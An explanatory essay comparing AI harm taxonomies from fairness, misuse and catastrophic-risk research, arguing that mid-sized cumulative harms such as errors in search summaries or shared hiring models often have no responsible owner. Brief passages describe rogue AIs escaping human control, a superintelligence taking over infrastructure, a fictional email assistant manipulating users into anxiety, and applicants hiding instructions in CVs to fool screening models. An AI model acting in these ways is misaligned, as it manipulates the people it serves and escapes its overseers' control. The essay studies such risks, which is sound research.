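# AI harms that fall between ethics and catastrophic-risk taxonomies

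## What it means for an AI harm to have no owner

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can damage people, groups, institutions and the environment, and researchers have published dozens of lists that sort the damage into categories. The lists come from researchers who study fairness, researchers who study deliberate misuse, and researchers who fear a catastrophe or human extinction. Legislators and AI companies have added rules. These schemes cover wrongs done to identifiable people and disasters that kill millions. Other harms fall between these two in size and build up across a society. Some of them have no owner, meaning that no regulator, ministry or company is clearly responsible for preventing them.

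Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results, offer an example. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run from a US location in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers' software could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. A claim that its source does not address may still be true, so the 4.1% is the better sign of error.

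Most of these errors probably do a reader little harm, such as a wasted trip, a poor purchase or a wrong date. But suppose the average user lost five cents to them over five years. With 2 billion users, the total would be $100 million, or $2 billion at one dollar each. Nobody has measured the real figure, and summaries could even save users money overall, since people who search without them also land on bad pages. Xu and colleagues found the sites behind the summaries more credible, on average, than the other results on the first page. The hypothetical totals only illustrate how trivial losses across this many users can add up to a large one, with no single event that a newspaper or a court would notice.

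When an AI harm has a named victim, that victim has somewhere to take a complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction after AI Overviews wrongly tied two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court treated the summaries as Google's own speech. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Publishers as a group have also drawn regulators' attention. The European Commission and the UK's competition authority are both looking at AI Overviews, and Xu and colleagues link that scrutiny to the traffic and advertising income publishers lose when readers stop clicking through.

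The reader with the wrong date is in a weaker position. The loss is too small to sue over, and it would be hard to prove because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, AI harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The loss also won't appear in a database of AI incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of such incidents, warns that some cumulative harms are unlikely to surface in publicly reported cases and may fall largely on end users.

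### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage to people, groups, institutions or the environment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition that covers both a negative event and a "negative social development". The second phrase includes damage that has no specific date. A hazard is anything that may cause a harm. The paper calls this a "risk source" and notes that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same thing. Risk, in the definition the paper takes from the European Union's AI Act, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a summary that contradicts its source is a hazard, the money or health that a reader loses by trusting it is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely that loss is and how severe it would be.

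AI systems can also cause harm when their components work as intended but interact poorly. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of how researchers measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles, makes this point while tracing how a component's attributes can lead to a hazard and then a harm.

A harm taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the harms or risks of AI into named categories. These categories often mix harms with hazards, which are conditions that make harms more likely. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 74 published frameworks, has 24 categories called subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definition of each. "Environmental harm" is a harm, while "competitive dynamics" (developers racing one another and releasing unsafe systems) and "governance failure" are hazards. A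 subject can therefore have its own entry in a taxonomy even though nobody has specified who gets hurt or how.

Systemic harm arises from many uses or systems together and falls on a society, a market or an institution. It differs from "systemic risk" in the AI Act, which is a legal label for certain general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a broad range of tasks. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A thousand smaller models could jointly cause a systemic harm even if none came near that threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes risk-based regulation more broadly for treating risks as attributes of systems and their impacts as fairly local outcomes.

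### Three research communities

Researchers on fairness and ethics publish mainly at two conferences founded in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that this community has long worked on injustice and on tangible harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants from one group. Its interests also extend beyond discrimination. A taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, described in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), includes harm to social systems as one of its five types.

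Misuse researchers study people who deliberately use AI to do damage, through scams, disinformation campaigns, malware or weapons. Some of their work starts from observed cases. Gipiškis and colleagues, for example, cite a taxonomy based on an analysis of how people already abuse generative AI. Because misuse always has a culprit, it is easier to say what preventing it would involve.

Researchers on catastrophic and existential risk, who make up much of the field known as AI safety, try to anticipate the dangers of very capable systems. They worry that AI could pursue goals its designers never intended or help someone kill large numbers of people. The field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather much of its recent work from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

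The three research communities overlap. Engineered pandemics, for example, interest both misuse and catastrophe researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the ethics and safety fields dividing the work and keeping to their own agendas without asking how the pieces interact. They warn that important issues can then be missed because they lie where the two fields meet. A slow decline in the accuracy of what the public reads seems to be one such issue. It doesn't single out a group, require a malicious actor or kill many people directly, so a researcher in any of the three communities could agree that it matters and still reasonably expect somebody else to study it.

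### How large a middling harm is

Calling a harm "middling" requires a scale. Saeri and colleagues built one for their survey of 272 AI experts, adapting earlier work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by researcher Simon Mylius. The scale has five levels, with anchors for ten areas of harm. The anchors for four of those areas follow.

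| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No impact, or slight irregularities | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
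| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | From over 1 million people to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

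A mid-severity harm is one whose expected size falls in the "substantial" or "severe" levels. These levels run from a single casualty to a million deaths, and from $1 million to $10 billion, so such harms are moderate only in comparison with a catastrophe.

The "severe" level ends at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. In the earlier example, an average loss of $25 per user would fall in this gap.

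The gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" arose when the researchers revised their draft scale, in which "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Six experts tested the draft while thinking aloud and found that figure too low. Estimates already put current damage from some risks above $10 billion a year (Saeri and colleagues cite one for cybercrime), and studies of global catastrophes tend to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers therefore raised the lower limit of "catastrophic" but left the upper limit of "severe" unchanged. A sixth level would have closed the gap, but they judged that it would burden the experts, who already had a great deal to rate, without making the answers much more precise.

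That choice is defensible for a survey of 24 risks, but awkward for anyone interested in large harms just short of catastrophe. The experts spread 100 percentage points over the five levels, so one who expected a $50 billion loss had to put points on "severe", which understates such a loss at least fivefold, or "catastrophic", which overstates it at least twofold.

The scale has other weaknesses for slow harms. The severity assigned to misinformation depends on the column. A widespread misinformation campaign counts as "minor" damage to democratic norms, but nationwide disinformation is listed as an example of "severe" harm from malicious content. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic shifts, which could bias the ratings.

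One of their experts raised a more basic difficulty when commenting on AI that works less well for some groups than for others. This expert thought the losses from poor decisions could easily exceed $100 million across the world economy, but asked whether harm should be measured absolutely or against a world without the AI system, and whether the gains of companies that profit from their rivals' errors cancel the losses. The scale has no rule for either question, and the same doubt applies to any estimate of how much AI Overviews harm their readers.

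### A test of ownership

Size alone does not tell us whether anyone is dealing with a harm. For that, three questions help:

1. Do taxonomies name the harm?
2. Does a research community study it as a main concern?
3. Does some body have the duty, the power and the means to reduce it?

A harm's owner is a body that meets the last condition and is accountable if it fails. A harm with no such body is unowned, even if many taxonomies mention it.

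The wording of the last question adapts a definition from Saeri and colleagues, who break responsibility into obligation, capability and causal influence. Duty corresponds to obligation, meaning that the actor should take the lead. Means correspond to capability, the skills and resources for the work. Power differs slightly from causal influence, because an actor can contribute to a harm without being able to stop it. A body has power when it can change the AI system or compel those who can. Experts in the survey rated responsibility as a whole, so a high rating shows whom they expect to act, but not whether that actor has to. Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none of them ends up holding it.

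Wrong answers in search summaries pass the first part of the test because the repository has a subdomain for false or misleading information that AI systems generate unintentionally, and another for the pollution of the information ecosystem. The answer to the last question depends on the country. In Britain the obvious owner would be Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. But the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July 2025 that the Act is designed to protect users only from harm that is illegal or affects children, which leaves out lawful mistakes that mislead adults.

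At a hearing in April 2025, the government and Ofcom gave MPs different views on whether the Act covers misinformation, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and Ofcom disagree about scope of Online Safety Act*. The government also holds that the Act already regulates AI-generated content, while Ofcom told the Committee that the legal position on generative AI was "not entirely clear". The Committee asked for legislation on generative AI platforms and the government declined, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). Google can make its summaries more accurate, but on the Committee's reading, the Act gives it no duty to adults over lawful errors.

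Some of this may be deliberate, so the lack of an owner does not prove neglect. The Committee also held that neither government nor private companies should act as arbiters of truth, and a legislature might reasonably decide that making an official body responsible for accuracy would do more damage than the errors.

The confusion over who is responsible for foreign disinformation, a much graver matter, is harder to defend. The repository has a subdomain for it, and misuse researchers treat it as a central subject. Britain also has a National Security Online Information Team, which monitors false narratives and raises them with platforms. Yet in 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called defence against Russian disinformation a "hot potato", because no organisation considered itself the lead. In 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that responsibility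 appeared to be split among the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and the technology department. The technology department replied that cross-government structures had been in place during the riots of summer 2024. The science committee was not satisfied and asked the government which department had "ownership".

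## How fairness and misuse researchers classify AI harms

The harms a taxonomy includes depend a good deal on where its makers looked. Fairness researchers have mostly collected harms from academic papers and news reports, and they tend to ask who gets hurt. Misuse researchers start with someone who wants to do damage and work out what AI would let that person do. Neither method works well for unintended damage to a whole market or society.

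### Five harm types from 172 texts

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) builds a taxonomy from existing computing research. The team, mostly from Google, searched an index of computing literature for eight phrases, including "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources through citations, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations, then discarded 38, leaving 172 articles and frameworks. Two researchers read these and gave each new kind of harm a code, and the team then merged the codes into five types.

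| Harm type | What it covers | Codes | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Systems that repeat demeaning or false beliefs about social groups | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative | Decisions that withhold information, opportunities or resources from some groups | 11 | 2 |
| Quality-of-service | Systems that work worse for some groups | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, including stalking, loss of control and loss of privacy | 66 | 4 |
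| Social system | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | 68 | 5 |

Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world. They focus mainly on harms to marginalised communities and, where possible, prioritise those communities' own accounts. The evidence they accept varies widely. One study in their collection found that speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Another text describes a woman whose former partner was operating her car's air conditioning through an app.

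The social system type has the most codes, but this may only mean that researchers share no vocabulary for it, since the codes count how many different things they had described. Allocative harm has had an agreed name since 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others introduced it to machine learning. Shelby and colleagues kept that name, but they developed the social system type while sorting their codes. Their search also favoured established terms, since it included "allocative harm" but no matching phrase for damage to societies. They concluded that there was more consensus and depth on harms such as the representational and allocative types, and that the range of other possible harms was probably "under articulated".

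An allocative harm involves a decision that denies someone something, such as a loan, so an auditor can compare refusal rates between groups. Its two subtypes, lost opportunities and lost money, are fairly easy to recognise. By contrast, a single subtype of social system harm, "macro socio-economic", covers digital divides, exploited data workers, unemployment, the loss of skills, damage to creative industries and flash crashes in financial markets. A laid-off illustrator and an investor caught in a flash crash would need different remedies. The taxonomy also has no threshold for how much unemployment would count as a harm, and no method for determining how much of it AI caused.

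Condensing the list this way is partly reasonable, because Shelby and colleagues wanted one that a product team with little background could use. They condensed the 66 interpersonal codes even further, into four subtypes. But someone whose ex-partner is stalking them is easy to identify as a victim, while the researchers note that people often feel the effects of social system harms indirectly and that no single incident need be the cause. A product team that reads "macro socio-economic harms" on a checklist has no obvious next step.

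The other, less visible limitation is that representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms all require a difference between social groups, so a system that treats everyone equally badly causes none of them, however many people it hurts.

### From language models to three layers

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, took a different route. The team, largely from the AI company DeepMind, drew on research in ethics, safety, linguistics and other fields, as well as news reports, work by civil society organisations and their own experience. They listed 21 risks in six areas:

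- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
- misinformation;
- malicious uses;
- harms from conversation with human-like systems;
- automation, unequal access and environmental damage.

The researchers described the harms in each area and the mechanism that produces them. Discrimination, for instance, arises because a model accurately reproduces the prejudice in its training text. The victims can be individual users, social groups or the general public. The researchers also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so the list could include harms that nobody had yet suffered. This standard of evidence is looser than that of an incident database, and it suits slow harms, which may be well advanced before anyone can document them.

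Weidinger and colleagues finished their list in the summer of 2021, and its exclusions reflect that date. They left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, risks that required superintelligence, harms from training models, and risks that depend on specific applications. A conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, followed at FAccT in 2022.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) revised the scheme more extensively and extended it to images, audio and video. The scheme still has six areas and 21 entries, but several entries are new. One covers exploitative data work, which the 2021 list had excluded. The erosion of trust in public information and the pollution of the information ecosystem also have their own entries now, whereas the earlier list had treated them as possible consequences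 of misinformation.

The 2023 paper also added three layers at which researchers can evaluate any of these harms. For misinformation, they work like this:

1. **Capability.** Does the system produce false statements?
2. **Human interaction.** Do people believe them, given who they are and how the product presents its answers?
3. **Systemic impact.** Do the false statements change what the public knows, or how far it trusts shared sources?

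The finding that 4.1% of claims in Google's AI Overviews contradicted their cited pages is a capability measurement. It does not measure how many readers believed those claims or whether public knowledge suffered. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become noticeable only across a whole system. Of these schemes, theirs comes closest to describing harm that builds up from trivial losses.

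But few tools existed to measure it. The team collected every evaluation of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Three-quarters tested text alone, and most examined a system's outputs without studying users or society. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, many of them narrow tests of gender or skin colour, while socioeconomic and environmental harms were among the least covered. These counts are now three years old, but a more lasting problem is that, as the researchers concede, evaluation may miss a harm altogether when its effects are small and its causes poorly understood.

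They also suggested that model developers take the main responsibility for measuring capabilities, application developers for measuring human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for measuring systemic impact. This division is sensible, since a public health agency knows more about public health than an AI company does. But it only covers who should evaluate a harm, and doesn't give a government that measures one any duty to reduce it.

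### A taxonomy for the public

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, thought existing schemes served developers and policymakers better than ordinary people. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call in 2023 and worked on the taxonomy without funding from companies or governments. They started from over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of harms and controversies involving AI and algorithms, and deliberately covered only near-term harms.

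The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, including physical, psychological, reputational, financial and environmental, which are divided into 69 specific harms. It defines harm as physical, psychological or other damage to third parties that results from using a system. The victim can be a person, a group, a business, society or the environment. Victims don't have to belong to a disadvantaged group, although discrimination has its own entry.

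Some of the specific harms come in pairs, one for individuals and one for society. For example, "personal health deterioration" is a physical harm, and "damage to public health" is a societal one. Abercrombie and colleagues explain that when many people's health declines, public health is likely to suffer too. Accumulated harm therefore has its own entry, at least for health.

Their standard of evidence is stricter than Weidinger's. A volunteer classifying an incident may call a harm "actual" only if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This guards against speculation, but it makes the taxonomy depend on what journalists, courts and researchers have noticed, and they rarely notice losses as small as those from a wrong search summary.

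The volunteers tested their categories in nine rounds during early 2024, producing over 1,000 classifications of 39 incidents and revising definitions where they disagreed. Nobody outside the group had tried the scheme before publication, so it is hard to know whether the general public finds it as clear as its makers intended.

### Schemes that start from an attacker

Misuse taxonomies are organised more simply. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential example by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, sorted threats by the kind of security they would damage: digital (for example, through automated hacking), physical (through weapons such as drones) and political (through surveillance and targeted propaganda). Much of the paper's analysis was forecast, since few people had yet used AI in these ways.

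*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, classifies the tactics people used in about 200 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It separates tactics that exploit a system's abilities, such as impersonating someone, from those that attack the system itself. These real cases are firmer evidence than researchers had in 2018, but the collection depends on press coverage, much as the AIAAIC Repository does.

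Both schemes cover only harms that involve an attacker, because each entry describes what somebody does and to what end. The 2021 DeepMind list covers accidents as well as malice. If a chatbot mistakenly gives a reader a dangerous dose for a common medicine, the injury belongs under misinformation. If a swindler used the model to write that false advice to sell more pills, the injury belongs under malicious uses, which Weidinger and colleagues define by people's intention to cause harm. The reader is equally ill in both cases, but a taxonomy devoted to misuse would include only the second.

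This is a sound way to plan a defence against fraudsters. A company can refuse their requests or close their accounts, and the police can arrest them, but none of these measures addresses honest mistakes.

The boundary of misuse is blurry in practice. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository and compared the results with human researchers' labels. The labels matched 83% of the time, and misuse was the category the model most often assigned wrongly. One disputed entry described an ideal system used for a purpose its creators had not intended. The model classified it under malicious actors, while the human researchers classified it under failures and limitations of AI systems. Marchal and colleagues likewise found uses that were troubling but neither openly malicious nor in breach of a product's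 terms.

Misuse can include improper use of a system by people who mean no harm, but the term doesn't easily cover thousands of customers using a product exactly as its maker intended.

### Later revisions

The DeepMind scheme has had the most lasting influence. According to Rao and colleagues, the builders of the MIT repository adopted its categories with minor changes and added a seventh, for AI systems' own safety problems, failures and limitations. The repository's subdomains therefore keep part of the older division of harms, including a separate category for malicious actors. The three layers are also still in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how language researchers treat disagreement between human annotators, presents them much as they were in 2023.

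Rao and colleagues also checked these categories against events. They compared risks that developers described in documentation for 2,672 models, risks from an early version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, which accounted for over half the incidents. Researchers focused more on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15%. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, and both groups had underrated them.

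Cumulative harms seldom reach incident databases, so we would expect their share to be low whether they were rare or common but unreported. The low share therefore doesn't show that researchers worry too much about society.

The rankings also vary between studies. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Rao and colleagues cite, sorted incidents from the same database into the DeepMind categories and found that the most frequent harms were those to human autonomy and integrity, and those involving representation and toxic content. Newer incidents may explain some of the difference, but neither ranking is a safe basis for deciding which harms deserve attention.

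Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general taxonomies are too broad to apply in a particular sector until the people who work there have adapted them. Their example is education. Schools may watch pupils more closely than the state may watch adults, but pupils also need somewhere to make mistakes without lasting consequences, so "privacy violation" means something different in a classroom. They worry that sectors with little money or expertise will struggle to adapt taxonomies alone, and that more powerful organisations could end up doing it for them.

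Their argument applies equally to recruitment. A general taxonomy can list the loss of a job opportunity, but it takes some knowledge of labour markets to see that losing one opportunity is very different from losing all of them.

### One hiring model, many employers

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%, so about three people would be rejected everywhere. If all five employers instead use the same model, which scores each CV identically every time, they all reject the same 2,000 people.

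There are 10,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, and each employer's error rate is the same, but the rejections now fall on a fifth of the applicants, who have nowhere else to apply.

Real employers would not differ this much. They read the same CVs and often share prejudices, so more than three people would be wrongly rejected by all five even without a common model. The model might also be better than the screening it replaced. If it wrongly rejected only 5%, total wrongful rejections would fall from 10,000 to 2,500, an improvement by most measures. Yet all five employers would still reject the same 500 people, compared with three under independent screening. Whether the model is better overall depends on how much worse it is to lose every opportunity than to lose one.

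The taxonomies would treat the case as follows.

| Scheme | What it would record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Opportunity loss, if the model disadvantages a marginalised group; perhaps a macro socio-economic harm | Applicants whom the model rejects for reasons unrelated to any group |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Unfair discrimination in CV screening | The effect of many employers sharing a model |
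| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Unfair performance between groups; wider effects, at the systemic layer | A specific entry for repeated rejection by different employers |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Opportunity loss for any applicant; discrimination where it occurs | The pattern across employers, unless a public source reports it |
| Brundage and colleagues; Marchal and colleagues | An applicant who tricks the model | Everyone the model wrongly rejects in normal use |

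The fairness taxonomies work well when a model is biased. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) describe a tool Amazon built to rank job applicants, which the company found was marking down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon tried to correct the tool and eventually abandoned it. Any of the fairness taxonomies could classify that harm, and an employer could look for it by comparing results for men and women.

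A résumé-screening model's errors are harder to classify when they have nothing to do with sex, race or another protected trait. The model might reject applicants for an unusual job title or a two-column layout. If men and women use two-column layouts equally often, their rejection rates match, and comparing the groups would not reveal the error. Under Shelby's scheme, the harm to these applicants might still fit within "macro socio-economic harms", but that subtype is so broad that few people would think to look for it there.

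Abercrombie's taxonomy does better because it defines opportunity loss to include losing a chance to secure a job, regardless of group membership. But the harm is hard to document, because an applicant who receives five rejections has no particular reason to suspect a common cause. Employers don't always reveal which software they use, and a journalist would have to connect the five rejections before the case could enter a public record.

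The problem fits best in the 2023 systemic layer. Weidinger and colleagues mention "algorithmic monocultures", the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms, but they discuss how this makes knowledge and creative work more uniform. They cite a paper on hiring there, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), which shows mathematically that employers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone. The research to support an entry on shared hiring models therefore already existed, but the taxonomy's only example that mentions hiring is about the better prospects of people who have access to generative AI.

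Misuse schemes would classify an applicant who hid instructions in a CV to fool the model as an attacker and the employers as victims, but would omit the 2,000 people whom the model wrongly rejected.

Finding those people would require following applicants from one employer to the next, which no single employer can do. The vendor might be able to if its contracts let it combine applicants' records from different customers, but doing so would create a privacy risk for the people it was trying to count.

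## How catastrophic-risk researchers classify AI harms

Catastrophic-risk researchers start with the worst outcomes they can foresee and work back to possible causes. Their lists therefore include harms that have no attacker and single out no social group, which misuse and fairness taxonomies tend to miss. But most of these lists leave out harms below a certain size unless those harms could help bring about something worse. Several recent papers argue that many ordinary harms could do so.

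### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort risks by cause. The three work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. They distinguish four sources:

- **Malicious use.** People deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm, for example through engineered pandemics, propaganda or mass surveillance.
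- **AI race.** Competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them.
- **Organisational risks.** Accidents happen at the organisations that build or run AI, such as the leak of a dangerous model from a company with poor security.
- **Rogue AIs.** Systems pursue goals their developers never intended, and people cannot regain control.

The AI race comes closest to the harms that fall between ethics and catastrophic-risk taxonomies, because it can cause harm that no participant intends. A company may be acting reasonably when it automates to keep up with its rivals, but if they all do it, the result could be mass unemployment and dependence on AI.

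This paper sets a high cut-off for severity, defining a catastrophe as an event with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people" and an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover. Neither definition includes a figure, but if every employer wrongly rejected the same 2,000 job applicants, the harm would fall far short of both.

Catastrophic-risk researchers do consider smaller harms as possible causes of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation already do damage, and argue that AI could worsen each of them until humanity cannot recover. They also reject the complaint that attention to catastrophe crowds out today's problems, since researchers can study several diseases at once. The risk of escalation gives catastrophe researchers much more reason to work on disinformation than on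 search summaries that get opening hours wrong, however many people these inconvenience.

### A decision tree for accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by whose actions lead to them. The two computer scientists, both at the University of California, Berkeley, borrow a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis. Every question has an exit for each possible answer, so that no case is left over. Their tree has five questions:

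1. Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

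Critch and Russell's tree has a lower cut-off. It covers harm "at a societal scale", and harm to individuals qualifies once it is "sufficiently widespread", though they don't say how widespread that is. In one of their fictional stories, an email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and over several years it makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful. Nobody dies, and few users could prove that they had lost anything.

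Another story resembles the case of many employers sharing one hiring model. In it, employers use a free prediction tool to screen applicants by how likely they are to be arrested in the next year. Rejected applicants struggle to find work and more often turn to theft. Police use the same tool to direct their investigations, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the tool then rates those people as even more likely to be arrested again.

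Critch and Russell also give a real example of diffuse responsibility, the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage. The loss at its peak would count as "catastrophic" on the five-level severity scale, which suggests that how long a harm lasts can matter as much as its size.

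Critch and Russell compare slow harms to lead in food. The amount in one meal is too small to notice, but lead builds up and can damage mental health. Americans rely on the Food and Drug Administration to prevent this, and in 2023 Critch and Russell found no comparable body for algorithms in the United States. They want one or more institutions to monitor how AI systems interact worldwide, because those interactions could cause harm that no company is responsible for preventing or even able to notice.

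That comes very close to describing an unowned harm, but the tree's first question is about who created a technology, and the creator does not always have a duty to prevent the harm. Google creates its AI Overviews, so their errors pass the first question and end up under "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", depending on what Google foresaw. Yet in Britain nobody clearly has a duty to prevent those errors. Conversely, no single trading firm caused the flash crash, but financial regulators are still responsible for keeping markets orderly.

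Diffuse responsibility can also make harm more likely, because people who expect no penalty have less reason to be careful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that developers may expect nobody to go to prison when a system's decisions break the criminal law, and that authorities may struggle to fine the organisations involved.

### Harm without accident or misuse

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a category of structural harms, which are neither accidents nor misuse. A summary of the paper by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gives nuclear deterrence as an example. A government that fears a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even though nobody has misused the AI and it works perfectly.

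A structural explanation is based on the incentives and conditions under which people act. A harm of any size can count as structural, because the category depends only on how the harm comes about. The category overlaps heavily with systemic harm.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a drawback of the word "structural" in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", he noted, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That may be true of an arms race, but the word can also help a company avoid blame for choices that made matters worse. Deciding who should address a harm doesn't require deciding who is to blame, because a legislature can change an industry's incentives without finding anyone at fault.

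The philosopher Toby Ord sets the strictest cut-off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as defining catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This definition excludes gradual harm, however bad the total.

| Scheme | Smallest harm covered | What the cut-off removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Devastation for vast numbers of people | Mid-severity harms, except as steps towards a catastrophe |
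| Critch and Russell | Harm across a society, with no figure | Harm to a few people, however grave |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | No minimum | Nothing on grounds of size |
| Ord | Permanent loss of humanity's potential in one decisive event | Every harm that humanity could recover from, and every gradual one |

### Accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Ord's definition leaves out a real danger. She calls the conventional view the "decisive" hypothesis. On that view a single superintelligent system, with goals that conflict with ours, spreads its influence through connected infrastructure faster than anyone can stop it. Her "accumulative" hypothesis needs no such system. The argument goes roughly as follows:

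1. Many AI systems cause separate, limited disruptions, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so disruptions spread between them.
3. The disruptions reinforce one another and gradually reduce society's ability to recover.
4. Once that ability is low enough, a modest shock can set off failures that nobody can reverse.
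5. Therefore AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no single AI system could.

She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions make a large total. She also offers a weaker version, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that humanity survives.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, old disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

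The trigger in this scenario doesn't suit the argument. A blackout that leaves billions of people without power would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that accumulated harm matters, the scenario would need an event that a healthy society could survive but a weakened one could not.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it did not cause an irreversible collapse, so it supports the second premise much better than the fourth.

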